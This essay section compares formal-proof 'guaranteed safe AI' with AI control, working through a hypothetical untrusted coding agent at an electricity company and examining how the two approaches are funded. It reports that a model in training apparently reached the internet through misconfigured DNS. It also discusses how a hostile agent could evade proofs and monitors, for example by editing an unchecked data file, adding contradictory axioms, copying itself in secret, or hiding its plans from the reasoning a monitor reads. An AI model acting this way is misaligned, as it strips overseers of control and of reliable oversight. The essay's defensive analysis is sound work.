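Guaranteed safe AI may have an advantage that partly makes up for its lost usefulness. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that people who don't trust one another can still check the same proof against the same specification. They compare this to nuclear treaties. Countries could ratify several of these largely because each side could verify that the others weren't turning their nuclear activities to military use.

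Suppose two companies agree to limit the computing power they use to train a model. Each could show that its data centre had kept to the limit by using a zero-knowledge proof, which proves a statement without revealing the information behind it, such as how the company trained the model. A control evaluation is harder to share in this way. To judge whether the red team was good enough, a rival would want to know about the model, the safeguards and the attacks, which a company has good reasons to keep secret.

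In the stag hunt, such a proof could remove the doubt that makes a player race. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player gains from racing even when it is sure that the other is holding back, so the proof would help less unless the agreement also penalized cheating. The rivals would also first have to agree on a specification. A limit on computing power is easy to state, but the companies might argue for years about what counts as an acceptable risk from an AI that does scientific research.

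A company could also publish a valid proof about one system and secretly run another, which is the problem Dickson raised about the buyer of a machine. Ammann proposes tying the proof to the system cryptographically and running the system on hardware that reveals tampering. The rival would then need to trust the hardware, and would want to know that the company had no other data centre. Nuclear inspectors address a similar worry about hidden sites with visits and surveillance as well as measurements.

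Ammann's thesis still lists this kind of portability among the programme's open challenges and says that a proof's value is limited by which parties are willing to act on it. Until researchers solve this problem, proofs can make an agreement easier to check, but the parties will still need inspections and some other way to find out what a proof leaves out.

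## Can the two be used together?

A developer can rely on proofs for some parts of a system and on adversarial tests for others. Verified software and hardware can confine an untrusted model while it works. AI control can make it safer to have untrusted models write specifications and proofs. Run-time monitoring can catch cases where the world model behind a proof has stopped matching reality.

Suppose an electricity company has a program that sends commands from its control room to circuit breakers in its substations. The company asks an untrusted coding agent to change the program so that field engineers can open breakers from their tablets instead of phoning the control room. The agent works in a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access, and submits its code with proofs. The company has to worry about both what the agent does while it works and what its code does afterwards.

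### Putting the agent in a verified sandbox

The company could try to prove that the agent can send data out of the sandbox only through the channel that carries its finished code. Joar Skalse gave a similar example in the forum discussion of Dalrymple and colleagues' paper, where he thought that proving an AI never communicates outside a trusted channel might not need a very detailed world model. The seL4 microkernel would be a natural foundation, since one of a microkernel's main functions is to keep programs apart. Ammann's 2026 thesis for ARIA lists seL4 among the verified components that withstood DARPA's red teams.

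Such a proof would also make a control evaluation more useful. The red team could skip the verified part and focus on everything else, such as stolen passwords, staff who make exceptions, and harmful code that leaves through the permitted channel. The company would still assume that the hardware works as described and that its model of the sandbox includes every way out, and it is easy to miss one. In September 2026, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家, an OpenAI model in training got limited internet access through misconfigured DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. A proof that considered only ordinary web traffic could have been valid and still missed this route.

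Verified components could do more than contain the agent. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest AI hardware that provably works only in one place, stops working after a fixed time or obeys a remote kill switch. They also suggest verifying the software that allocates a data centre's computers, so that no unauthorised program can use them. This would make it much harder for an agent to set up a hidden copy of itself there, one of the threats on Google DeepMind's list. OpenAI already has a kill switch that doesn't rely on proofs. IT之家 reports that a central "control room" can stop further output from research models within 35 seconds, without needing each research task to shut itself down. A proof could show that the stop command works from every state the software can reach, but not that 35 seconds is fast enough or that anyone will give the command.

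One critic, apparently Hatfield-Dodds, said that better software security would be great but isn't really an AI safety agenda. Others replied that it would help AI control directly and make it harder for a hostile state to steal a careful company's model. Ammann also favors verified software because AI that finds bugs helps attackers as much as defenders, whereas software without exploitable bugs could free defenders from having to find flaws before attackers do.

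The replies seem right about control. A company that runs its safeguards on ordinary software is relying on a capable model not to find the software's flaws, and in July 2026 a model found flaws in OpenAI's. Ammann's hope of escaping the contest between attackers and defenders is too optimistic, because attackers can still target whatever the proofs assume.

### Getting specifications from a model that might be lying

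In the same forum discussion, the sceptic who argued with Skalse doubted that even vast amounts of AI labour would be enough to build the world model Dalrymple wanted. The sceptic added that anyone who isn't optimistic about using that labour safely should think even less of the plan, and mentioned two ways to make it safe, control and using only narrow AI. Control is more relevant here because ARIA now expects general-purpose models to do much of the work.

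Proofs need the least supervision, because the proof checker rejects invalid ones, but they still need some. According to Ammann's thesis, every theorem in the planned database will be true if the checker and its axioms are sound. An axiom is a statement that the checker accepts without proof. If an agent could add an axiom that contradicted another, it could prove anything, including that a dangerous program was safe. So the company has to keep agents from changing the checker or the axioms, and people should check which axioms each proof uses.

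Specifications and world models need much more supervision. Ammann would have narrow AI systems help human experts write them, and the experts would still audit the result.

The electricity company could run a control evaluation on the audit. Suppose a red team hides a flaw in each of 200 draft specifications, and the reviewers, with help from a trusted model, miss ten of them. The company could estimate that about 5% of such flaws get through. A better prover wouldn't lower that figure, because it would only prove that the program met the flawed specification. This estimate is reliable only if the red team's flaws are as hard to spot as the ones a hostile model would write.

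### Watching for a broken assumption

The proofs about the new program also depend on how the equipment behaves. For example, a proof might rely on breakers always reporting correctly whether they are open. A monitor can check this by comparing each report with the current on the line. If a breaker reports that it is open while current is still flowing, the program stops accepting commands from tablets and hands over to the control room.

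Here the company can prove that the program hands over whenever the monitor detects a mismatch, but it has to test whether the monitor detects real faults. It also assumes that a false report will show up in something the monitor measures, early enough for the control room to act.

Monitoring can also be used to estimate how reliable an assumption is. Suppose the monitor has checked 300,000 breaker operations and every report was correct. By the 3/n rule, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than one report in 100,000 is wrong, as long as conditions stay the same. If a proof covers the next 1,000 operations and depends only on this assumption, its conclusion should hold with a probability of at least 99%. Neither the monitoring record nor the proof could support that figure alone. But the calculation treats wrong reports as accidents. An attacker who can falsify a report will wait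 until it does the most damage, so 300,000 correct reports are very weak evidence that no such attack will happen.

Research on world models might help with AI control even if it never leads to proofs. Skalse thought a world model was unlikely to become a schemer unless its developers trained it to pursue a task or to imitate someone who might scheme. The sceptic doubted that anyone could guarantee this without understanding the model. But the sceptic also thought scheming would stop being a substantial threat if developers had an equally capable second model with no goals of its own, because they could use it as a monitor. Bengio's Scientist AI is meant to be roughly this kind of model.

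### What the company can prove about the agent's code

| Question about the new program | Best evidence | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Can it read or overwrite memory it has no right to use? | Proof | Whether the compiler and processor behave as modelled |
| Can an account without permission open a breaker? | Proof | Whether the right accounts have permission, and who is holding the tablet |
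| Does it treat the control room's commands as the old program did? | Proof | Whether the old program was right |
| Does its response time give away a secret key? | Proof about a model of the processor, plus measurements | Whether the model includes every source of delay |
| Can engineers use it correctly in an emergency? | Trials with engineers | Whether real emergencies resemble the trials |
| Should one engineer be able to open a breaker alone? | Judgement | Whether the people deciding have thought of the consequences |

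The row about response time gives an example of a side channel, a way for a program to leak information without sending it openly. The sceptic agreed that a developer could make an AI's code safer by requiring a proof that the code has no side channels.

The row about the old program leaves out the difficulty of working out what that program was meant to do. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could infer this from the code, with help from the program's users, and then write a replacement. This would save a lot of work when nobody has written a specification. But if the old program sometimes carries out the same command twice, the AI might take this for intended behaviour, and the new program would then provably do the same. Somebody who knows the substations has to say which parts of the old behaviour to keep.

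A hostile agent could do harm without breaking any of the proofs. Suppose the company proves that only accounts in the group "field engineers" can open breakers. The agent could write 3,000 lines of flawless code and then add a contractor's account to the group by changing one line in a data file that the proof doesn't cover.

Proofs and human review complement each other best here. If reviewers read 300 lines an hour, those 3,000 lines take ten hours. Once the checker has confirmed that the code is memory safe and obeys the access rule, the reviewers can spend most of that time on the specification, the data files and the request itself. This benefit is lost if the company cuts their time from ten hours to one.

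The request may be unwise even if the agent is honest. Two engineers might each open a breaker without knowing about the other, and together cut off power to a hospital. Once somebody has thought of this, the company can add a rule that no command from a tablet may leave a hospital without power, and use its map of the network to prove that the program obeys the rule. People can turn some judgements into specifications this way. But they can't learn from a proof which rule they have forgotten, and a hostile agent that noticed the problem would have no reason to mention it.

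### The case for an "anytime" portfolio

Dalrymple and colleagues propose an "anytime" portfolio that combines tests requiring few resources with guarantees requiring many. In computer science, an anytime algorithm has a usable answer ready whenever it is interrupted. The portfolio is likewise meant to provide as much protection as is feasible at each stage.

The electricity company could follow this advice by starting with an ordinary sandbox, a monitor and human review, replacing the core of the sandbox with a verified one when it can, and later requiring a proof of the access rule. If a much more capable agent arrived partway through, the company would still have the safeguards it had already put in place.

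However, a partly verified sandbox may protect nobody, whereas a red team that finds half the serious flaws has usually done something useful. If the company verifies the kernel but leaves an unverified network program with full access to the machine, the agent will attack the network program. So for the portfolio to be useful at any time, researchers have to choose pieces that protect something by themselves, such as a lock on the breaker that no software can override.

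### Does a guarantee need a monitor?

Hatfield-Dodds's objection that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless depends on how much people expect a guarantee to cover. The researcher who compared guaranteed safe AI to Swiss cheese argued that anything short of a complete solution to AI risk is Swiss cheese, and Ammann had written that guaranteed safe AI isn't a complete solution. Another participant thought Ammann was claiming only that guaranteed safe AI isn't Swiss cheese in itself, although the whole collection of approaches to AI safety might be.

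The researcher works on guaranteed safe AI despite the argument about its name. If every component and every connection between components has a guarantee, errors can come only from a difference between the world model and the world, or between the specification and what people want. The researcher considers the remaining conceptual problems easier than those in alignment or control.

If the electricity company's verified program opened the wrong breaker, engineers could check the map of the network, the equipment and the rules rather than the code. The monitor is meant to catch some of those errors. The certificate is still a guarantee relative to its model, but the company shouldn't call the whole arrangement guaranteed, because it also depends on reviewers, passwords and a monitor that nobody has proved will notice every fault.

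### Barriers that fail together

The same researcher said that a portfolio's strength depends on how quickly it can add layers and how uncorrelated their weaknesses are. The correlation can matter more than the quality of each layer.

Suppose the sandbox and the monitor each fail once in 100 attacks. If their failures are independent, both fail in the same attack only once in 10,000:

1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000

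Now suppose that a single administrator's account can switch off both, and that in one attack in 200 the agent gets hold of it. That accounts for half of each barrier's failures. If the other half are independent, then

chance that both fail ≈ 1/200 + (1/200 × 1/200) ≈ 1/199

This is about 50 times as high as the first estimate. The company expected the second barrier to divide its risk by 100, but it only halved it. Improving the two barriers would hardly help, because the account would still defeat both once in 200 attacks even if they never failed for any other reason. A third barrier would add almost no protection if the same account could switch it off. If the account couldn't, and the third barrier also failed once in 100 attacks, the risk would fall to about one in 20,000.

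Separate tests wouldn't reveal the problem, because each barrier would show the expected failure rate of about 1%. Running 300 attacks against both together would give the company a 78% chance of seeing at least one joint failure, but only if the red team tried to get the account as often as a real attacker would. If the rules of the test put that account off limits, the test would miss the problem no matter how many attacks the company ran.

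Proofs and monitors can share a weakness too. If the access rule and the run-time monitor use the same list of field engineers, then once the agent has added the contractor to that list, both will treat the contractor's commands as legitimate. The company could have the monitor use payroll records instead. It could also prove that no single account can change both the list and the payroll records, which would remove this link between them. Other links might remain, such as a manager who approves changes to both without reading them.

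OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) described four layers of protection, meant to reduce the company's dependence on any single safeguard. OpenAI wrote that the July incident showed why it shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone, and it now monitors all internal uses of its models that involve tools. This is a sensible change, but a model's ability may cause several layers to fail together. The model best able to find a new flaw in the sandbox may also be the best at keeping its plans out of the reasoning that the monitor reads. OpenAI acknowledges that monitoring depends on how much models reveal, and tests this before deployment.

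### A safety case with both kinds of evidence

A safety case can bring all this evidence together, because each step of its argument can use whatever evidence suits it. In 2024, Anthropic sketched some safety cases using a definition from the UK's AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute). It warned that a full safety case could easily run to hundreds of pages. Anthropic thought a mathematical guarantee of an AI system's real-world safety was probably infeasible, but that a safety case should ideally support a bound on the probability of catastrophe.

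*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts arguments that an AI system is safe into four categories. A developer can argue that its system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would prevent one, or that the system is trustworthy even though it could do harm. For much more powerful systems, the developer might rely on the judgement of credible AI advisers. Proofs and red-team results can both support the argument from control measures. For example, a developer could prove that the sandbox has only one exit and test how well reviewers inspect what leaves through it.

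Suppose the electricity company wants to show that the chance of the agent causing a serious outage within a year is below 1%. It might estimate the risk from each route separately:

| How the agent could cause an outage | Main evidence | Estimated chance in a year |
|---|---|---|
| It escapes from the sandbox | Proof, with an allowance for a route missing from the model | 0.2% |
| Its harmful code passes the checks | Control evaluation | 0.5% |
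| Its code is correct, but an assumption behind the proof fails | Monitoring records | 0.2% |

The total is 0.9%, so the case just succeeds. Unlike the calculation for the two barriers, this one doesn't require the events to be independent, because the chance that at least one of them happens can't be higher than the sum of their separate chances.

Another proof about the sandbox would lower the total in the table by at most 0.2 percentage points. Most of the uncertainty is in the control evaluation. If its estimate is five times too low, the total rises to 2.9% and the case fails. Redwood's discount for its own evaluations suggests that an error this large is quite possible. The company would do better to look for a harmful change that its reviewers often miss and find a way for a machine to check for it.

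OpenAI took a step towards safety cases on 29 September 2026, when it published guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists their three pillars as alignment training, containment and monitoring. The guidelines don't cover deployment. OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admitted it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that several senior managers should review each case and that any of them should be able to veto the training run.

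None of the measures in these reports is a formal proof, but a proof could strengthen some of them. OpenAI wants a training run to pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. The software for this could be fairly simple, and OpenAI could try to prove that no run continues past the deadline with an unacknowledged alert. It would still have to test whether the monitor raises an alert when it should, and assume that the pause comes before the harm. Such a proof also wouldn't have been enough to prevent the July attack, because staff responded to an alert beforehand but decided there was no need to stop the test.

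thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thinks that OpenAI would be miles ahead of current practice if it fully implemented its guidelines, but that even this wouldn't amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. One worry is the reliance on a list of risks. This is much the same problem as a world model that leaves out a way for the agent to escape, and neither a proof nor a longer list can show that nothing is missing.

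thezvi would also like companies to count an attempt at something harmful as an incident even if a safeguard prevented it. This would be an important addition to a gatekeeper, which rejects any code that lacks a valid proof. Most rejected code will come from agents that made a mistake or couldn't find a proof. If the company throws it all away, it may also throw away the only evidence that an agent was trying to sabotage the breakers. It should keep the rejected code and have people and trusted models search it for patterns.

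ARIA's plans come closer to a true hybrid. In her thesis, Ammann describes systems made up of a main controller, a run-time monitor and a backup, with one certificate for how the three behave together. In other cases, an AI planning tool would give recommendations with checkable guarantees and leave the decision to people. She also wants tools that direct reviewers' attention to the choices that matter and record where each change came from, so that a small team can oversee a much larger number of agents. ARIA will have to test with real reviewers whether such a team would catch an agent trying to mislead it.

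## Do they compete for researchers and money?

Even if a developer can use proofs and AI control in the same system, somebody has to pay for both and find people to do the work. The two approaches could compete for grants, staff, or the attention of companies and governments. If they compete for grants, we should find a funder that considered both and cut one to pay for the other. If they compete for staff, we should find people leaving one field for the other, or turning down jobs in one to work in the other. Competition for attention is harder to document. The best evidence would be a company or government that said it neglected one approach because of its work on the other.

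### What ARIA's £59m pays for

ARIA has committed £59m, or about £17m a year, to its Safeguarded AI programme, which runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027.

ARIA divided the money among separate calls for proposals. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, began with mathematical theory in April 2024, because most of his plan depended on progress in that work. ARIA then invited ten teams to work on applications (ARIA, 2024), and later issued calls for social scientists and lawyers (ARIA, 2024) and for software developers (ARIA, 2025).

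| Work | Money offered | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical theory | Up to £3.5m for the first year, then an estimated £1.9m | ARIA lists 22 projects |
| Proof software and user interfaces | £14.2m | ARIA had allocated all its money for tools by May 2026 |
| Social, legal and political questions | £3.4m, then £1m | ARIA now counts this as part of the work on tools |
| Machine learning | £18m | ARIA cancelled the grant |
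| Applications such as energy networks and clinical trials | £5.4m, then £8.4m | ARIA kept the first phase and dropped the second |
| Cybersecurity, added in May 2026 | £20m | ARIA called for three to six teams to build verified software and one to attack it |

Without the cybersecurity call, these offers total about £56m, close to the whole £59m budget. Machine learning was the largest item, at about £18m, or 30% of the budget. According to Ammann's thesis, ARIA moved that money to the tools to make them more ambitious and finish them sooner.

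After that change, the amounts no longer add up to the £59m that ARIA still gives as the programme's budget. Paying every surviving offer in full, adding £18m to the tools and spending £20m on cybersecurity would bring the total to about £67m. Some of the work must therefore be costing less than ARIA offered, which makes the table a better guide to its plans than to its spending.

Other funding is harder to assign to one approach. ARIA's separate Scaling Trust programme offers grants of £100,000 to £3m. Some of the money pays for research to turn "empirical security into provable guarantees" for AI agents, but the programme also covers tools that help agents negotiate with one another. Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals* describes a fund of $4.5m to $5.5m a year for security technologies for AI-relevant systems. A verified sandbox and a better monitor could both plausibly qualify,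 so the two approaches might compete directly for these grants. The fund's rejected applications would be better evidence of competition than its total budget.

### What a fair comparison would include

A comparable total for control would have to include Redwood Research's budget, control research at the UK's AI Security Institute, whatever part of the institute's Alignment Project goes to control, philanthropic grants, and AI companies' control teams.

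The company teams are the hardest to count. Google DeepMind's monitor mostly flags agents that misunderstood their instructions or were too eager, so a company might pay for much the same software even if it weren't worried about scheming. The engineers' salaries could reasonably count as spending on control or on ordinary product development. Without a total for control that settles how to count them, ARIA's £59m doesn't show which approach is better funded.

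ARIA also looks for work that is unlikely to happen without its funding, which makes direct competition less likely. Companies have commercial reasons to build monitors for their agents, but much weaker reasons to pay for a new mathematical language. If ARIA had never started Safeguarded AI, it would probably have spent the money on another neglected technology, although some control research might also have qualified.

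### Who does the work

For the theory projects, Dalrymple wanted people who work on subjects such as string diagrams, which represent processes as boxes joined by wires, and logics for reasoning about probability and time. He also wanted researchers in category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies structures through the relations between them. He was willing to pay people who make educational videos about mathematics too, because engineers would need to learn some of these ideas to use the tools.

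ARIA lists projects led by researchers at universities including Edinburgh, Pisa and Tallinn, and by a few independent researchers. Most of the projects are on the mathematics of computation, with titles such as "Event Structures as World Models". Vanessa Kosoy's project on learning-theoretic AI safety is an exception because it continues an existing line of alignment research, but it is also mathematical and very different from testing a monitor.

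The call also required applicants to explain how their project differed from the research they would do without ARIA's money. For most of these people, that research would probably be other work in mathematics or computer science. A specialist in string diagrams whom ARIA rejected would be unlikely to start red-teaming language models instead.

Control needs people who can build monitors, find security holes and train a model to carry out an attack. Redwood Research thinks a control evaluation takes careful work by competent, well-resourced people with strong support from the company that owns the model. That support may matter as much as money, because a foundation can pay an outside researcher's salary but can't give them access to an unreleased model.

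The machine-learning grant that Dalrymple cancelled would have competed with control much more directly, and was the part of ARIA's programme most likely to hire people away from it. He wanted a British non-profit that could attract world-class machine-learning researchers and engineers, and required it to have excellent computer security. Applicants had to find at least £3.6m from other funders, some of whom might otherwise have supported control. An AI company could have applied by setting up a separate non-profit, perhaps with some of its own staff.

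Some of that overlap came back with the cybersecurity call in 2026. ARIA wants teams that combine security engineering, formal methods and the use of AI. The central red team needs people who can use AI to break into systems, which is also useful in a control evaluation. The targets are different, but an experienced security engineer could probably learn either job.

ARIA expects a typical team that builds verified software to have two to four people. Its call planned for at most six teams, which would employ 12 to 24 people in total. That is a tiny number for the software industry, but it could matter in a young field such as AI control if many of these people would otherwise have worked there.

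Much of a larger budget may go to computing rather than to hiring more people. ARIA estimates that a team will spend up to £200,000 on computing in an average eight-week cycle. A team working from September 2026 to the end of November 2027 would have time for about eight cycles, so its computing could cost £1.6m, roughly half of a £3m grant.

AI could reduce the demand for specialists in formal proof. A commenter on Goldhaber and Omohundro's 2024 article worried that programmers would have to change how they work and that much of the world's infrastructure would need upgrading. Omohundro replied that programmers don't need to learn formal verification themselves, only to realise that it is important and get AI to do it.

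If he is right, the two approaches could compete more for staff. AI can take over much of the search for proofs, but people still have to decide what a system must do and what an attacker might try. Security engineers are good at anticipating attacks, and control needs them too. The best evidence would be a record of where the members of ARIA's new teams worked before and which other jobs they turned down.

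### What became of the 2024 projects

Goldhaber and Omohundro proposed 14 projects in 2024 but didn't fund them. They generally advised preparing for better AI tools instead of putting large efforts into building systems with the tools available then. A software team might spend a year building a safe controller for an industrial process, when two years later an AI could write and verify the same controller in an afternoon. On this view, the cheapest useful work was writing the specifications and models that later tools would need.

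Some later projects resemble their ideas:

| Idea in 2024 | Closest later work | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Better ways to write specifications | ARIA's tools for writing and checking them with AI | In development |
| A library of formal descriptions of statistical and machine-learning methods | ARIA's theory projects on probabilistic programs and verified machine learning | Research, with no complete library |
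| Accurate digital models of physical systems | HASH's models of biopharmaceutical supply chains | Preparation for industrial use |
| Small, fully verified demonstration networks | ARIA's cybersecurity projects | No published results yet |
| A provably unpickable mechanical lock | Apparently none | The bet on it resolves at the end of 2026 unless someone makes the locks |

The list may not have caused any of this. Dalrymple asked for theory on probabilistic programs in April 2024, three months before the conversation that Goldhaber and Omohundro's article summarises.

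Tegmark has also moved from proposals to software. In November 2025, he described his team's work on a formally verified version of the messaging app Signal. This would be a useful test of the approach, because many people rely on Signal and attackers have good reasons to look for flaws in it. But it would be an ordinary security product, so it wouldn't show that a gatekeeper can contain a powerful AI.

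Projects involving physical objects have done worse. The person who bet that someone would build the lock, apparently Goldhaber, later put his chance of winning below 10%, and he needed about 9% to break even. He had expected at least one relevant project combining software with a physical device to start within six months, but none had.

Goldhaber and Omohundro also described a hopeful scenario for 2025, in which groups would adapt Meta's Llama 4 model to write verified software and the world's software vulnerabilities would rapidly disappear. That didn't happen, and OpenAI's agents were still finding unknown flaws in July 2026.

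A list of ideas doesn't give anyone a budget or a deadline, which would explain the lack of physical projects more simply than competition from control would. ARIA also removed a likely source of money when it dropped its second call for physical applications, but it moved its focus to cybersecurity, not to control.

### Competition for attention

Goldhaber and Omohundro thought society tends to respond to threats only after they have caused harm. They suggested having a plan for secure infrastructure ready for when an AI-powered attack made people demand one.

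The July 2026 incident at OpenAI was a small test of this idea. It made a leading developer reconsider its safeguards, though it didn't bring down a power grid. OpenAI's later plans relied on monitoring, containment and alignment training, and press reports on its training guidelines didn't mention formal proofs. Control clearly got more of the company's attention than proofs did, but this is weak evidence that it took attention away from them, because OpenAI needed safeguards it could use within weeks. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI had rejected an engineer's proposal to verify part of the sandbox on the grounds that it already had a monitor.

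Redwood Research wants people outside AI companies to press them to commit to control, while Tegmark and Omohundro want laws requiring hardware that checks proofs. A government that expected proofs soon might also put off rules about monitoring, and companies could then deploy untrusted models with neither safeguard. But both approaches can be pursued at once, and the Singapore Consensus recommends research on both monitoring and quantitative verification.

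Omohundro thinks that a lack of attention has already done great damage to formal methods. He blames a 1979 article by three computer scientists, which argued that ease of formal verification shouldn't dominate the design of programming languages. He believes it set computer science back by decades. This is a large effect to attribute to one article, especially when proofs were so laborious to write, but his belief helps explain why he objects so strongly when critics call verification overrated.

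### Where the next pound should go

Redwood Research argues that control deserves at least about as much investment as alignment, but it didn't say how much guaranteed safe AI should get. Ammann calls guaranteed safe AI a critical part of a portfolio and argues that it deserves serious investment even though nobody can promise it will succeed. A funder supporting 100 researchers could satisfy both by assigning 40 to alignment, 40 to control and 20 to guaranteed safe AI.

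They would be more likely to disagree about where the next researcher should work. Redwood's best argument is that people can make progress on control with the models that already exist. That is a strong argument for a funder who expects dangerous models soon. The best argument for guaranteed safe AI is that companies have less reason to pay for it, so an outside grant may change more. But AI may soon do the work more cheaply, which is the reason ARIA gave for cancelling its largest grant.

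The critics object that the best results of guaranteed safe AI will be in ordinary software security. ARIA's recent spending partly supports this, and so does its argument for the cybersecurity call. ARIA estimates that cyberattacks cost several trillion pounds a year worldwide, and that 30% to 40% of this comes from attacks on software itself, without tricks such as phishing or tampering with suppliers. It concludes that a robust defence would be worth at least £1tn a year.

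On that estimate, preventing 1% of the damage for one year would be worth £10bn, so the £20m call would be worth its cost even if it had a one in 500 chance of achieving that. The estimate is rough, and a handful of verified components may prevent far less than 1% of the damage. Still, the possible benefit is large enough that a government could reasonably pay for this work out of its cybersecurity budget.

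Most of the £1tn would come from stopping attacks by people, including people who use AI. Verified software can also help contain a hostile model, as a stronger sandbox would, but that is only part of the benefit ARIA is counting. An AI safety fund that aims to contain untrusted models would greatly overstate the protection its money would buy if it used the whole £1tn to compare this work with control.

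Competition would also become more serious if the plans grew. The commenter who worried about programmers and infrastructure thought that building the provably safe infrastructure Omohundro wants would take at least a "5-10-year Manhattan project", even with powerful AI assistance. A project of that size, far larger than ARIA's programme, would need a large share of the world's security engineers and would almost certainly leave fewer for control.

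None of these figures shows that funding one approach has reduced funding for the other. The one large transfer, the £18m from machine learning, stayed within Safeguarded AI. If either approach is holding the other back, it is more likely to be by competing for the few people who know both machine learning and security, and budgets alone can't show whether that is happening.
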